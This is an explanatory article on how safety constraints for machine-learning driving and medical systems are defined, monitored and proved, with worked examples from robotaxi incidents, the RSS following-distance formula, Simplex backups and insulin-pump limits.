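# Safety violations by machine learning systems in healthcare and driving, and the monitors meant to catch them

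## What counts as a safety violation

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples, rather than following rules that someone wrote out. These systems now do work in which a mistake can injure people. They drive taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, and they help clinicians read scans, operate and set doses. Developers, regulators and hospitals put limits on these systems, and some add monitors that watch a system at work and raise an alarm when it goes outside those limits. How often systems break their limits, and how well the monitors catch it, depends first on what counts as a violation.

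A *safety constraint* is a condition that a system must meet to prevent a hazard, such as staying stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing. A *violation* is any failure by a deployed system to meet a safety constraint, whether or not anyone gets hurt. For example, a robotaxi that drives past the bus on an empty street commits a violation that won't appear in any injury report.

An *automated driving system* (ADS) does all of the driving under certain conditions, whereas driver assistance needs constant human supervision. Those conditions are the system's *operational design domain* (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and times for which its maker designed it to work safely. The closest concept in medicine is a device's *intended use*: the patients, purpose and setting for which a regulator authorised it.

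### Why the limits of a learned system are hard to state

In a hand-written program, a limit is usually a line of code. A conventional infusion pump can block any dose above a stored maximum, and an engineer can read the code for that limit and test doses on either side of it. A neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images has no such line. Its developers train it on labelled images, adjusting millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, and what it learns about pedestrians is spread across those numbers. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, concludes that because nobody wrote the model's specification, its operating boundaries are hard to determine and formal guarantees are unattainable. Testing cannot provide those guarantees either, because camera images vary in too many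 ways to try them all. Developers also cannot rely on the model's confidence score, because it can be high even when the answer is wrong.

Some errors occur because the data a model receives in use differs from its training data, which engineers call a *distribution shift*. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer images has to detect people in winter coats. A single input unlike the training data is an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input. Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing the road in front of a model that has no category for dogs, so every answer it can give is wrong. Many OOD inputs cause no harm, though, and models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the best model at the time of the survey identified only about 91% of the images correctly at its first attempt, even though the test images came from the same source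 as the training images.

A car's operational design domain (ODD) is supposed to set its operating limits before anyone drives it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, explain why experts struggle to write a complete one. An ODD has to give a range for each parameter, such as speed or time of day, and also the relations among parameters, such as the tightest turn a car can make at a given speed. The ranges can be fairly obvious, but the relations are sometimes almost impossible to define beforehand, for instance when they involve the weather. A speed limit and a rainfall limit may each be sensible, yet driving at both limits on a worn road may be unsafe. They propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition gets a zone of influence around it, and a new condition counts as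 inside the ODD if the combined influence at that point passes a threshold. This method shows which conditions the data cover, but establishing whether the system behaves safely in them takes separate evidence.

### Error, violation, hazard and harm

News reports and even technical papers tend to confuse four things. A *model error* is a wrong output. A *violation*, as defined above, occurs when the whole deployed system fails to keep a constraint. A *hazard* is a situation that can lead to harm under bad but foreseeable circumstances, and *harm* is the injury itself. The table follows one invented chain of events in healthcare and one in driving.

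| | A robotaxi approaches a stopped school bus | A pump doses insulin from a learned forecast of blood glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The camera model takes the flashing red lights for ordinary tail lamps | The model forecasts rising glucose when the level is falling |
| Violation | The car drives past the bus | The pump delivers insulin although glucose is below the clinician's cut-off |
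| Hazard | A car is moving beside a bus from which children may step | A sleeping patient has too much insulin in the body |
| Harm | The car hits a child | The patient has a seizure |

The chain from model error to violation, hazard and harm can stop at any step, and it can also start partway through. A car may misidentify the bus as a lorry but commit no violation because it stops anyway when the vehicle in front does. A violation can also occur without a perception error, as when the camera model identifies the lights correctly but the planning software releases the brakes too early. Similarly, the insulin pump's forecast may be perfect but its cut-off wrong because someone mistyped it. A hazard can arise without any violation, as when a patient takes a correct dose and then skips dinner. Whether a hazard leads to harm often depends only on luck, such as whether a child steps out during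 those two seconds. A count of injuries will therefore miss most violations, and a count of model errors will include many that never mattered.

### Where constraints come from, and who decides

The most familiar constraints come from traffic law. A police officer can allege a breach and a court can confirm it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, looks for defects in the product and does neither of these things. This is why its letter to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, referred to "potential traffic safety law violations". That investigation began with 22 reports and later included cars that drove in the opposing lane with oncoming traffic nearby. If there is a safety defect, the manufacturer must carry out a *recall*, a formal correction. For software this is often an update, and the cars stay in use.

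Engineering standards cover hazards that traffic codes don't mention. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, addresses hazards that arise even when every part works to specification, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for the developer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its stated use. It also calls for measurements in service that would reveal a false claim in that argument. The developer, rather than the police, decides whether the system meets these standards, and under UL 4600 an independent assessor checks the work.

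The manufacturer also defines the ODD, so it largely decides what counts as leaving it. Outsiders may not know the ODD's limits. NHTSA has asked Waymo to state its ODD in each area and whether the car was inside it during each incident under investigation. The spaces for these answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

In medicine the manufacturer proposes the intended use and the regulator authorises the device for it. An American doctor may still lawfully use the device on other patients or for other purposes, on clinical judgement. A hospital can therefore depart from the intended use legally and still expose patients to a model that nobody tested on people like them. Clinical protocols, the written rules of a hospital or professional body, add further constraints, such as requiring a second nurse to check a high-risk dose. A ward's own staff are usually the ones who notice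 a departure, and the hospital's safety committee judges it. If the patient sues, a court judges the care again by the legal standard, after hearing experts who may well disagree.

### Three levels of constraint

Constraints apply at three levels, whatever their source. *Conditions of operation* limit where, when and on whom a system may be used. Examples are operational design domains (ODDs) and intended uses. Constraints on *behaviour* specify what the system must do while it operates, such as stopping at a red light or staying under a maximum dose. Constraints on *outcome* prohibit a result or limit how often it may occur.

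A system can fail at one level and pass at another. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that in 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded road at reduced speed. The car should not have been operating there, but slowing down was reasonable behaviour as far as it went, and nobody was inside to be harmed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes Waymo cars that passed school buses with flashing red lights. Those cars failed on behaviour even where no child was near.

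A remedy can also belong to a different level from the failure. Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, which led to the recall in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Motor1 reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving while its engineers worked on the behaviour. This narrowed the cars' operating conditions until the software could handle them.

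Many medical outcome constraints are rates, so a single case cannot show that a tool has violated one. Suppose a regulator authorises an imaging tool on evidence that it finds nine tumours in ten. If a hospital uses it as intended and it finds nine tumours but misses the tenth, the patient with the missed tumour is harmed even though the tool has performed as promised. Conversely, if a tool authorised for adults is used on a child, its conditions of use are violated even if it reads the scan correctly.

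European law on AI incidents works almost entirely at the level of outcome. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
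- serious harm to property or the environment

A car that illegally passes a school bus but hits nobody has not caused a serious incident in this sense. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, according to Latham & Watkins. The company that supplied the system therefore judges first whether an incident was serious.

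The European Commission published its draft guidance expecting reporting to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act. The reporting requirement, Article 73, is in Chapter IX, so it may formally have kept its old date. However, it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and on the natural reading a medical device does not count as a high-risk system under the Act until August 2028.

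Even then, its reach in these two fields will be modest. Cars fall mainly under the EU's separate law on vehicle approval. For medical devices, which already have their own reporting rules, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

### A disputed case: Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary notice from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and headed north on 24th Street. Five vehicles were queued in the southbound lane.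 The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo defends the car's response in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), stating that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. By Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference would matter a great deal to a child, because impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. The 6 mph figure is Waymo's own, and the Board's notice gives no impact speed.

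According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency opened its investigation to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" before the impact, given that it was near a school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were about. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they keep to posted speed limits there, and how the company responded after the impact. It has asked Waymo how the company maps school zones, how often each car has crossed one, and how the software recognises children and groups of children.

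Waymo's blog post does not name its model of an attentive driver, but the company has published one of this type. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a simulated driver who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. In 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes, Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the simulated human prevented 10. To make the comparison fair, they had the simulated human enter each conflict with the same prior driving as the Waymo car, including its speed. They wanted to isolate *collision avoidance*, the emergency braking and steering. They set aside *conflict avoidance*, in which they include keeping to the speed limit and "managing occlusions", that is, allowing for what a parked vehicle may hide.

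If the 14 mph figure comes from a model built this way, it describes a human driver who starts from the same spot as Waymo's car, already going 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before the child came into view, since a child stepping out between cars at drop-off time is an ordinary event. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, asks Waymo to release its video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged.

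The two speeds Waymo gives allow a rough estimate of how much the earlier choice mattered. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces that square by 17² − 6² = 253. A car travelling at 15 mph starts with a square of only 15² = 225, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it before it reached the girl. The estimate ignores the moment brakes take to bite and the uncertainty in "approximately 17". Still, starting 2 mph slower might have helped more than the entire reaction-time advantage Waymo claims.

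The 15-mph figure is relevant because the collision took place in a school zone with a 25-mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of one with a 15-mph limit. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car was probably over the 15-mph limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the published facts do not establish it. The car had come out of a turn a few car lengths back and may well have been gaining speed, and going from 15 to 17 mph within 30 feet takes only gentle acceleration. Newton also says the Board found that the car did not behave recklessly, but the Board's notice contains no such finding and leaves every aspect of the crash under investigation.

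Whether the car violated a constraint depends on which constraint is applied. No public information places the street outside Waymo's ODD. Koopman thinks Waymo should have kept its cars away from school scenes altogether, but that would be a new operating condition rather than an existing one. Judged by outcome, the car broke any rule of the form "never strike a pedestrian". If one accepts Waymo's model, the car kept the rule "do no worse than an attentive driver once the conflict has begun". The girl's minor injuries would probably fall short of "serious harm" under the European definition.

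Whether this case counts as a violation depends on how the car behaved. The car was under the posted limit at the point of impact, but its speed inside the 15-mph zone is unpublished. California also forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the conditions, whatever the posted limit, and "appropriate caution" is a similar requirement. The car may have violated that requirement, and Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver gives no evidence either way. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press (*Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*) that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. This is relevant to blame, but it does not determine how fast a car should pass a line of stopped vehicles outside a school at half past eight.

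### Constraint, monitor and fallback

A demand for caution protects nobody until someone turns it into a condition that a machine can check. For that street, the condition might be a limit of 10 mph beside stopped vehicles near a school at drop-off time. The exact number is debatable, but the other two parts of a protection need a specific limit to work.

The next part is a *runtime monitor*, a component or procedure that watches the system while it operates and raises an alarm when the system crosses a limit or is about to. Here it would compare the car's speed with its map, the clock and the vehicles around it. A monitor can raise an alarm when there is no violation (a *false alarm*) or fail to raise one when there is (a *missed violation*). Reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency brake that relies on a simple laser.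 The laser detects obstacles but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for every obstacle would be of little use. Distinguishing them requires a camera and a learned model, so the monitor then has the same weakness as the system it watches.

The last part is the *fallback*, the response to the alarm. It can be a safe stop, a switch to a simpler controller, or a handover to a human, depending on who is there to take over. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. The NTSB notes that at this level no driver has to step in, and the car must manage failures and reach a safe stop by itself. The insulin pump in the table would suspend delivery and sound an alarm to wake the patient. Both responses can be dangerous, because a car that stops in a freeway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it, and a patient with type 1 diabetes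 cannot go without insulin for long.

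## What can be proved from a written constraint

Once engineers have written a constraint as a formula, such as a speed limit of 10 mph beside stopped cars outside a school or a minimum for blood glucose, a program can check recorded or live data against it. For some systems, a mathematician can also prove that the system will never violate the constraint. Every such proof depends on assumptions about the world, which may be false for a given street or patient.

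Proof appeals to engineers partly because road testing is so slow. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, calculate how much testing would be needed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They put the rate for American drivers at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they expect the public to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a billion hours without a fatal accident would prove little, because a car that averages one per billion hours has a 37% chance of having none in its first billion.

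### From a sentence to a score

Engineers often write constraints in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. A statement consists of comparisons, such as "glucose is at least 70", modified or joined by *not*, *and*, *always*, *eventually* and *until*. The last three each take a time window, as in "always, for the next 20 minutes".

Each statement also has a *robustness score*, the margin by which the data satisfy or violate it. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules for calculating the score. The score of a comparison is the distance from the limit. *Not* reverses the sign. *And* takes the smaller of two scores, because both conditions must hold. *Always* takes the smallest score in its window, and *eventually* takes the largest.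 A positive score means the data satisfy the constraint, and a negative score means they violate it. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive, so the score can't show whether a reading of exactly 70 satisfies "never below 70", even though the constraint allows it.

Suppose a patient wears a sensor that reads glucose every five minutes, and the constraint is "glucose never below 70 mg/dL". If the readings are 92, 81, 74 and 68, the margins above 70 are 22, 11, 4 and −2. The *always* operator takes the smallest margin, so the score is −2, which means the constraint was violated by 2 mg/dL.

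Suppose the clinician had instead written "not below 70 for longer than 15 minutes". In the logic, this becomes "always, eventually within 15 minutes, glucose is at least 70". The next three readings are 69, 73 and 80. For each reading, the program finds the best margin in the 15-minute window that starts there, then takes the worst of those results. The windows that start at 92, 81 and 74 score 22, 11 and 4. The window that starts at 68 scores 10 because it includes the 80, and every later window also includes the 80 and scores at least 10. The overall score is +4, so the same readings satisfy this constraint. A hospital's count of violations depends on which wording is used, and that choice is a clinical judgement about how much a short dip matters, since the mathematics doesn't favour either.

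The wording also affects how soon a monitor can give an answer. A sensor reading of 68 violates "never below 70", and no later reading can change that, but the 15-minute constraint is still undecided. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for scoring incomplete records like this one. A pump that responded only after a violation was certain would act too late, so some monitors forecast the score, and some of those attach a statistical guarantee to the forecast.

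A score can be misleading when a constraint mixes units. Lin and colleagues use a standard test problem in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The score is the smaller of the two margins, so it compares degrees with lengths. It can never exceed 2.4, and the pole's angle cannot affect it until the pole is within 2.4 degrees of its limit. A hospital monitor that combined glucose with heart rate would have the same problem unless its designers put both margins on a common scale.

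### A safe following distance

Some traffic rules are easy to translate into formal logic. German law, for example, requires drivers to leave enough room to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system for checking a language model's driving decisions. It turns this rule into a temporal-logic formula that requires the gap to exceed a safe distance whenever another vehicle is in front, although calculating that distance is difficult.

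The best-known answer comes from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed. It starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that nobody has given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, they imagine the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at a rate bmax. The rear car takes a time t to respond and accelerates at a rate a throughout that time. Then it brakes at bmin, a rate it can always achieve. If the rear car starts at speed vr and the front car at vf, four distances matter:

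- During the response time, the rear car covers vr·t at its original speed.
- Its acceleration adds ½·a·t².
- It is now travelling at vr + a·t, and braking from that speed takes a further (vr + a·t)²/(2·bmin).
- The front car also moves forward while it stops, by vf²/(2·bmax), which gives the rear car that much more room.

The safe distance is therefore

d = vr·t + ½·a·t² + (vr + a·t)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

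or zero if the result is negative. Take two cars at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s². The terms are 10, 0.25, 55.1 and 25 metres, and the safe distance is about 40.4 metres. At that speed the gap is almost exactly two seconds, which matches the rule of thumb that many human drivers learn.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, but if bmin is smaller than bmax, it also rules out an earlier collision. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car slows down faster than the rear one, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end, and the formula covers both.

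Repeating this argument gives a rule for a whole journey. Whenever the gap falls to the safe distance, the rear car must make the *proper response*, which is to start braking at bmin or harder within the response time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and a car that makes the proper response from that moment stops in time, so it never hits the car in front.

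The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 56.5 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35.0 m |

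The last row matches the formula in *SanDRA*, which has no term for acceleration. The two versions differ by more than 5 metres, but both are reasonable interpretations of the same duty to keep a safe distance.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the mathematics with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems. They proved that the distance is safe for all permitted values of the parameters, both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on. They also proved that it is the minimum, since any smaller gap ends in a collision in the worst case. They left sideways movement, such as a lane change, for later work.

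They then used the proof to generate a monitor that compares what a car does with what the proved model allows. In one simulation, they gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented the crash, but the controller carried on and the cars collided.

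### An untrusted controller with a verified backup

A proof about two cars in a lane doesn't prove anything about the software that drives one of them, which contains neural networks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report that formal verification has severe scaling problems with large networks. They recommend keeping the learned model out of the system's trusted core and surrounding it with parts that engineers can verify.

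The *Simplex architecture* is the standard way to do this. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple backup controller trades performance for safety. A switch selects between them, and it must hand control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

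The backup controller must take over while it can still keep the system safe. A car heading for a wall at 40 mph from one metre away has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore separates *admissible* states, in which the system is within its limits now, from *recoverable* ones, from which the backup can keep it there. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region as the largest set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup is in control. The switch checks each command from the learned controller before the system carries it out, and hands control to the backup if the command would take the system out of the recoverable region within one time step.

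The system starts inside the recoverable region, which contains no unsafe states. At each step, either the learned controller's command keeps the system inside the region, or the backup takes over and keeps it there. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state. This proof doesn't depend on how the learned controller works. The system would stay safe even if the controller issued commands at random, although it would accomplish little.

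Phan and colleagues illustrate the region with a small wheeled rover whose backup brakes as hard as possible. A rover at speed v that brakes at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so its state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than that. Suppose the rover moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², so that it needs 1 metre. With an obstacle 1.3 metres away, the learned controller outputs a command to hold speed for another tenth of a second. That would leave 1.1 metres, so the switch lets the command through. Repeating the command would leave only 0.9 metres, so the switch activates the backup instead, and the rover stops 10 centimetres short of the obstacle.

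An insulin pump needs a wider margin because it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Suppose the insulin under a patient's skin can lower glucose by another 30 mg/dL. A backup that suspends delivery must then take over above 100 mg/dL to keep glucose above 70. Calculating that drop requires a model of the patient's body, and the true figure changes with exercise and illness. One of Phan and colleagues' case studies is an artificial pancreas, which, like the rover, needs a model to decide when to switch to its backup.

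In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over, which suits a test flight but not a taxi ride. Phan and colleagues return control to the learned controller when a simulation shows that it would not trigger the switch again soon, or when the system is well away from the boundary. While the backup is in control, they retrain the learned controller on its mistake. Returning control does not weaken the safety proof, because the switch still checks every command.

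Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that RSS fits easily into this design. The safe distance determines when the switch acts, and the proper response is the backup. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) adds that the main controller should regain control only when the gap exceeds the safe distance by a clear margin, which is in effect a minimum robustness score. The combination also avoids the difficult task of proving anything about the main driving software. However, each RSS rule covers one kind of situation, such as following in a lane or meeting at a crossing, and somebody has to write and prove each rule. In situations without a rule, Hasuo accepts that the main controller drives as well as it can, without a guarantee.

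### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the learned controller completely, even if its command was only slightly too fast. A *safety filter* instead changes the command by as little as possible. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which engineers usually call h. It is positive while the system is safe and falls to zero at the boundary. The filter's rule is that h may fall only at a limited rate, and that the limit tightens as h gets smaller:

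rate of change of h ≥ −k·h

for some positive constant k. If the system obeys this rule, h can approach zero but never cross it, in the way that repeatedly halving a number never makes it negative. At each moment a computer looks for the permitted command closest to the one the learned controller requested.

A car approaching a stopped lorry at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it at 5 m/s², needs 10 metres to stop. Let h be the distance to the lorry minus this stopping distance, and let k be 0.5 per second. At 30 metres from the lorry, h is 20, and the rule allows the car to hold its speed but not to accelerate. If the car were still doing 10 m/s at 20 metres, h would be 10 and it would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. At the same speed at 10 metres, h would be zero and only full braking would be allowed. A Simplex switch with the same boundary would do nothing until just before 10 metres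 and then brake fully, a difference passengers would notice.

A filter has to solve an optimisation problem while the system runs and can cause chattering, a rapid switching between commands, according to Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer's *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). Simplex avoids the optimisation, but it interrupts the learned controller more often than necessary if engineers can prove only a small recoverable region for the backup. Jäger and colleagues reduce that problem by keeping several backups and choosing among them to suit the situation. In their tests on path-following robots, the system stayed safe even when they deliberately introduced faults. The two methods can also be combined, as in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), which uses barrier functions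 to build the backup controller for a Simplex system.

The hard part of either method is finding the region or the function. Engineers can find one for a car braking in a straight line because its motion follows a simple equation, but no equation describes a patient's response to a drug as accurately.

### When the measurements are wrong

All these proofs are about true distances and speeds, but a car has only its sensors' estimates. If the front car is moving at 18 m/s but the rear car's sensors measure 20 m/s, the safe distance is 45.1 metres rather than the calculated 40.4, so a rear car that keeps the calculated gap is almost 5 metres too close. If the sensors miss the front car, the rear car has no distance to put into the formula. Perception failures of this kind have occurred on real roads. Lin and colleagues state that their monitor needs error-free knowledge of the system's state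 and of the obstacles around it, and Phan and colleagues likewise give both controllers access to the full state.

Engineers can allow for an error of limited size by adding it to the safe distance. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) explains why this is not enough for a strict proof. Random sensor noise has no firm upper limit, so there is always some chance of a run of bad readings. Taking more readings lowers that chance, but a braking car has little time to take them. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, paid for the study.

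Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye propose redundancy, with at least two independent sensing systems detecting every object. If each system misses a dangerous object once in about 30,000 hours, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss together about once in a billion hours. A company can feasibly test each system separately on around 100,000 hours of recorded driving. The calculation fails if the misses are related, as they may be when heavy rain degrades both a camera and a laser.

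*ScenicProver* (2025) combines proof and testing for a car with automatic emergency braking and three distance sensors. A proof checked in the language Lean shows that the braking filter is correct. The car uses the median of the three readings, which is accurate if two of the sensors are, because it either is one of their readings or lies between them. The argument relies on manufacturers' guarantees for the accuracy of the radar and the laser. Simulated tests cover the case in which the car lacks an accurate distance, with a target confidence of 99.9%. The final claim depends on the proof, the guarantees and the tests, so it is no stronger than the weakest of them.

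Other engineers put the safeguards closer to the sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds a verified backup to perception and lets the learned and verified parts exchange information. Zheng and colleagues want every perception component to report "unknown" when it meets conditions it wasn't designed for, so that the planner doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

A system can also monitor the assumptions behind its own safety proof. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. The proof that the vehicle will avoid obstacles assumes, among other things, that its sonar measures distances to within a set error and that it responds to commands as its model predicts. Murky water can break the first assumption and a strong current the second.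 A false assumption does not always mean danger. For example, an error in the measured distance to an obstacle is irrelevant if the vehicle has detected no obstacle. The proof holds while all the relevant assumptions do, so the vehicle is at least as likely to be safe as those assumptions are to hold. The weak point is that the vehicle has to estimate that likelihood from the same sensors the proof relies on.

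### When others break the rules

RSS keeps a car safe only if the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than bmax. Koopman and colleagues list ways real traffic can break such assumptions. The vehicle ahead may hit a boulder and stop instantly, or swerve to reveal a much slower vehicle. Another car may cut in, or the road may become icy halfway through an emergency stop.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can give a dangerously wrong answer if the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose, ignoring response time, that the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 9 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². Each car needs exactly 50 metres to stop, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car starts out 10 m/s faster and gains 10 metres in the two seconds before their speeds are equal. With any smaller gap, it would hit the front car while both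 were still moving. The original theorem is still correct, because it requires bmin to be smaller than bmax, but an engineer who programs the formula without that condition could get an unsafe distance. Koopman and colleagues provide an extended formula that covers these cases.

Assuming the worst case makes the required following distance impractically large. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (about 56 mph) with different levels of grip. With ordinary good braking for both cars, the safe distance was about 40 metres. With the rear car on ice and the front car on an excellent surface, it was 727 metres. Few people would buy a car that always kept the larger gap, and other drivers would constantly pull into it.

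One proposal is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into many small segments, such as "flat, dry highway at 54 to 56 mph" or "possible ice on a hill", and prove a safe distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right segment. Engineers can handle this with weather data and maps, and by having the car test its own brakes from time to time.

Someone still has to decide which behaviour by others a car should be ready for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set these values, but so far an industry standard has done more than regulation to guide this decision. IEEE 2846, which the engineers' association IEEE published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) calls behaviour *reasonably foreseeable* if it is technically possible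 and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, including junctions with hidden road users, the standard lists the quantities that need a limit. When a car is following another vehicle, one of these is how hard the vehicle ahead may brake.

The overview presents these limits as symbols rather than numbers. It found only two regulatory precedents at the time. Germany allowed designers to assume that a vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s², which would give 45.4 metres in the worked example. A United Nations rule treated braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, but that figure applies to the automated car's own braking. Since then, *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) has derived limits for four situations from recorded traffic, and IEEE 3321, from April 2025, advises companies on choosing and testing their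 values. An amendment to the main standard, which IEEE (2026) dates to May 2026, adds more types of road user and more situations, including lane changes according to IEEE (2022).

The standard makes assumptions explicit so that outsiders can dispute them, but it does not ensure that they are true. If a company takes its braking limit from recorded traffic, some drivers will occasionally exceed it, so the proof applies only as often as drivers stay within the limit. The scope statement on IEEE's *WG* page excludes errors of perception and prediction, and says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. All the voting members of the working group are companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators only sometimes attend as observers. Industry engineers know the subject best, but their employers benefit from assumptions that let cars drive faster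 and closer together.

### A proof of the wrong constraint

A system can satisfy its constraint and still do harm, because the proof covers only the hazards that somebody wrote down. A pump that suspends insulin whenever glucose might fall below 70 satisfies the constraint "never below 70", even if the patient goes without insulin all night and glucose climbs dangerously. Adding an upper limit helps, but suspension alone is then no longer a valid backup, so the engineers have to design and prove a new one.

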